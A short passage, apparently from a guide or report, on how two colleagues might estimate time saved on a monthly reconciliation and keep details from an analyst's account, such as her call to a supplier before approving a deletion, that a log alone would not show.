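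To estimate the time saved, the two of them could look up how long last month's reconciliation took, if it was of similar size and somebody kept a note. One earlier month would give only a rough comparison. Asking her again in different words would not help much, since METR's respondents gave inconsistent answers to differently worded questions.

The colleague should also keep any details in the analyst's account that he could not have learned from the log. The analyst phoned the supplier to check before she approved the fifth deletion, but someone reading only the log might think she approved it without checking anything.
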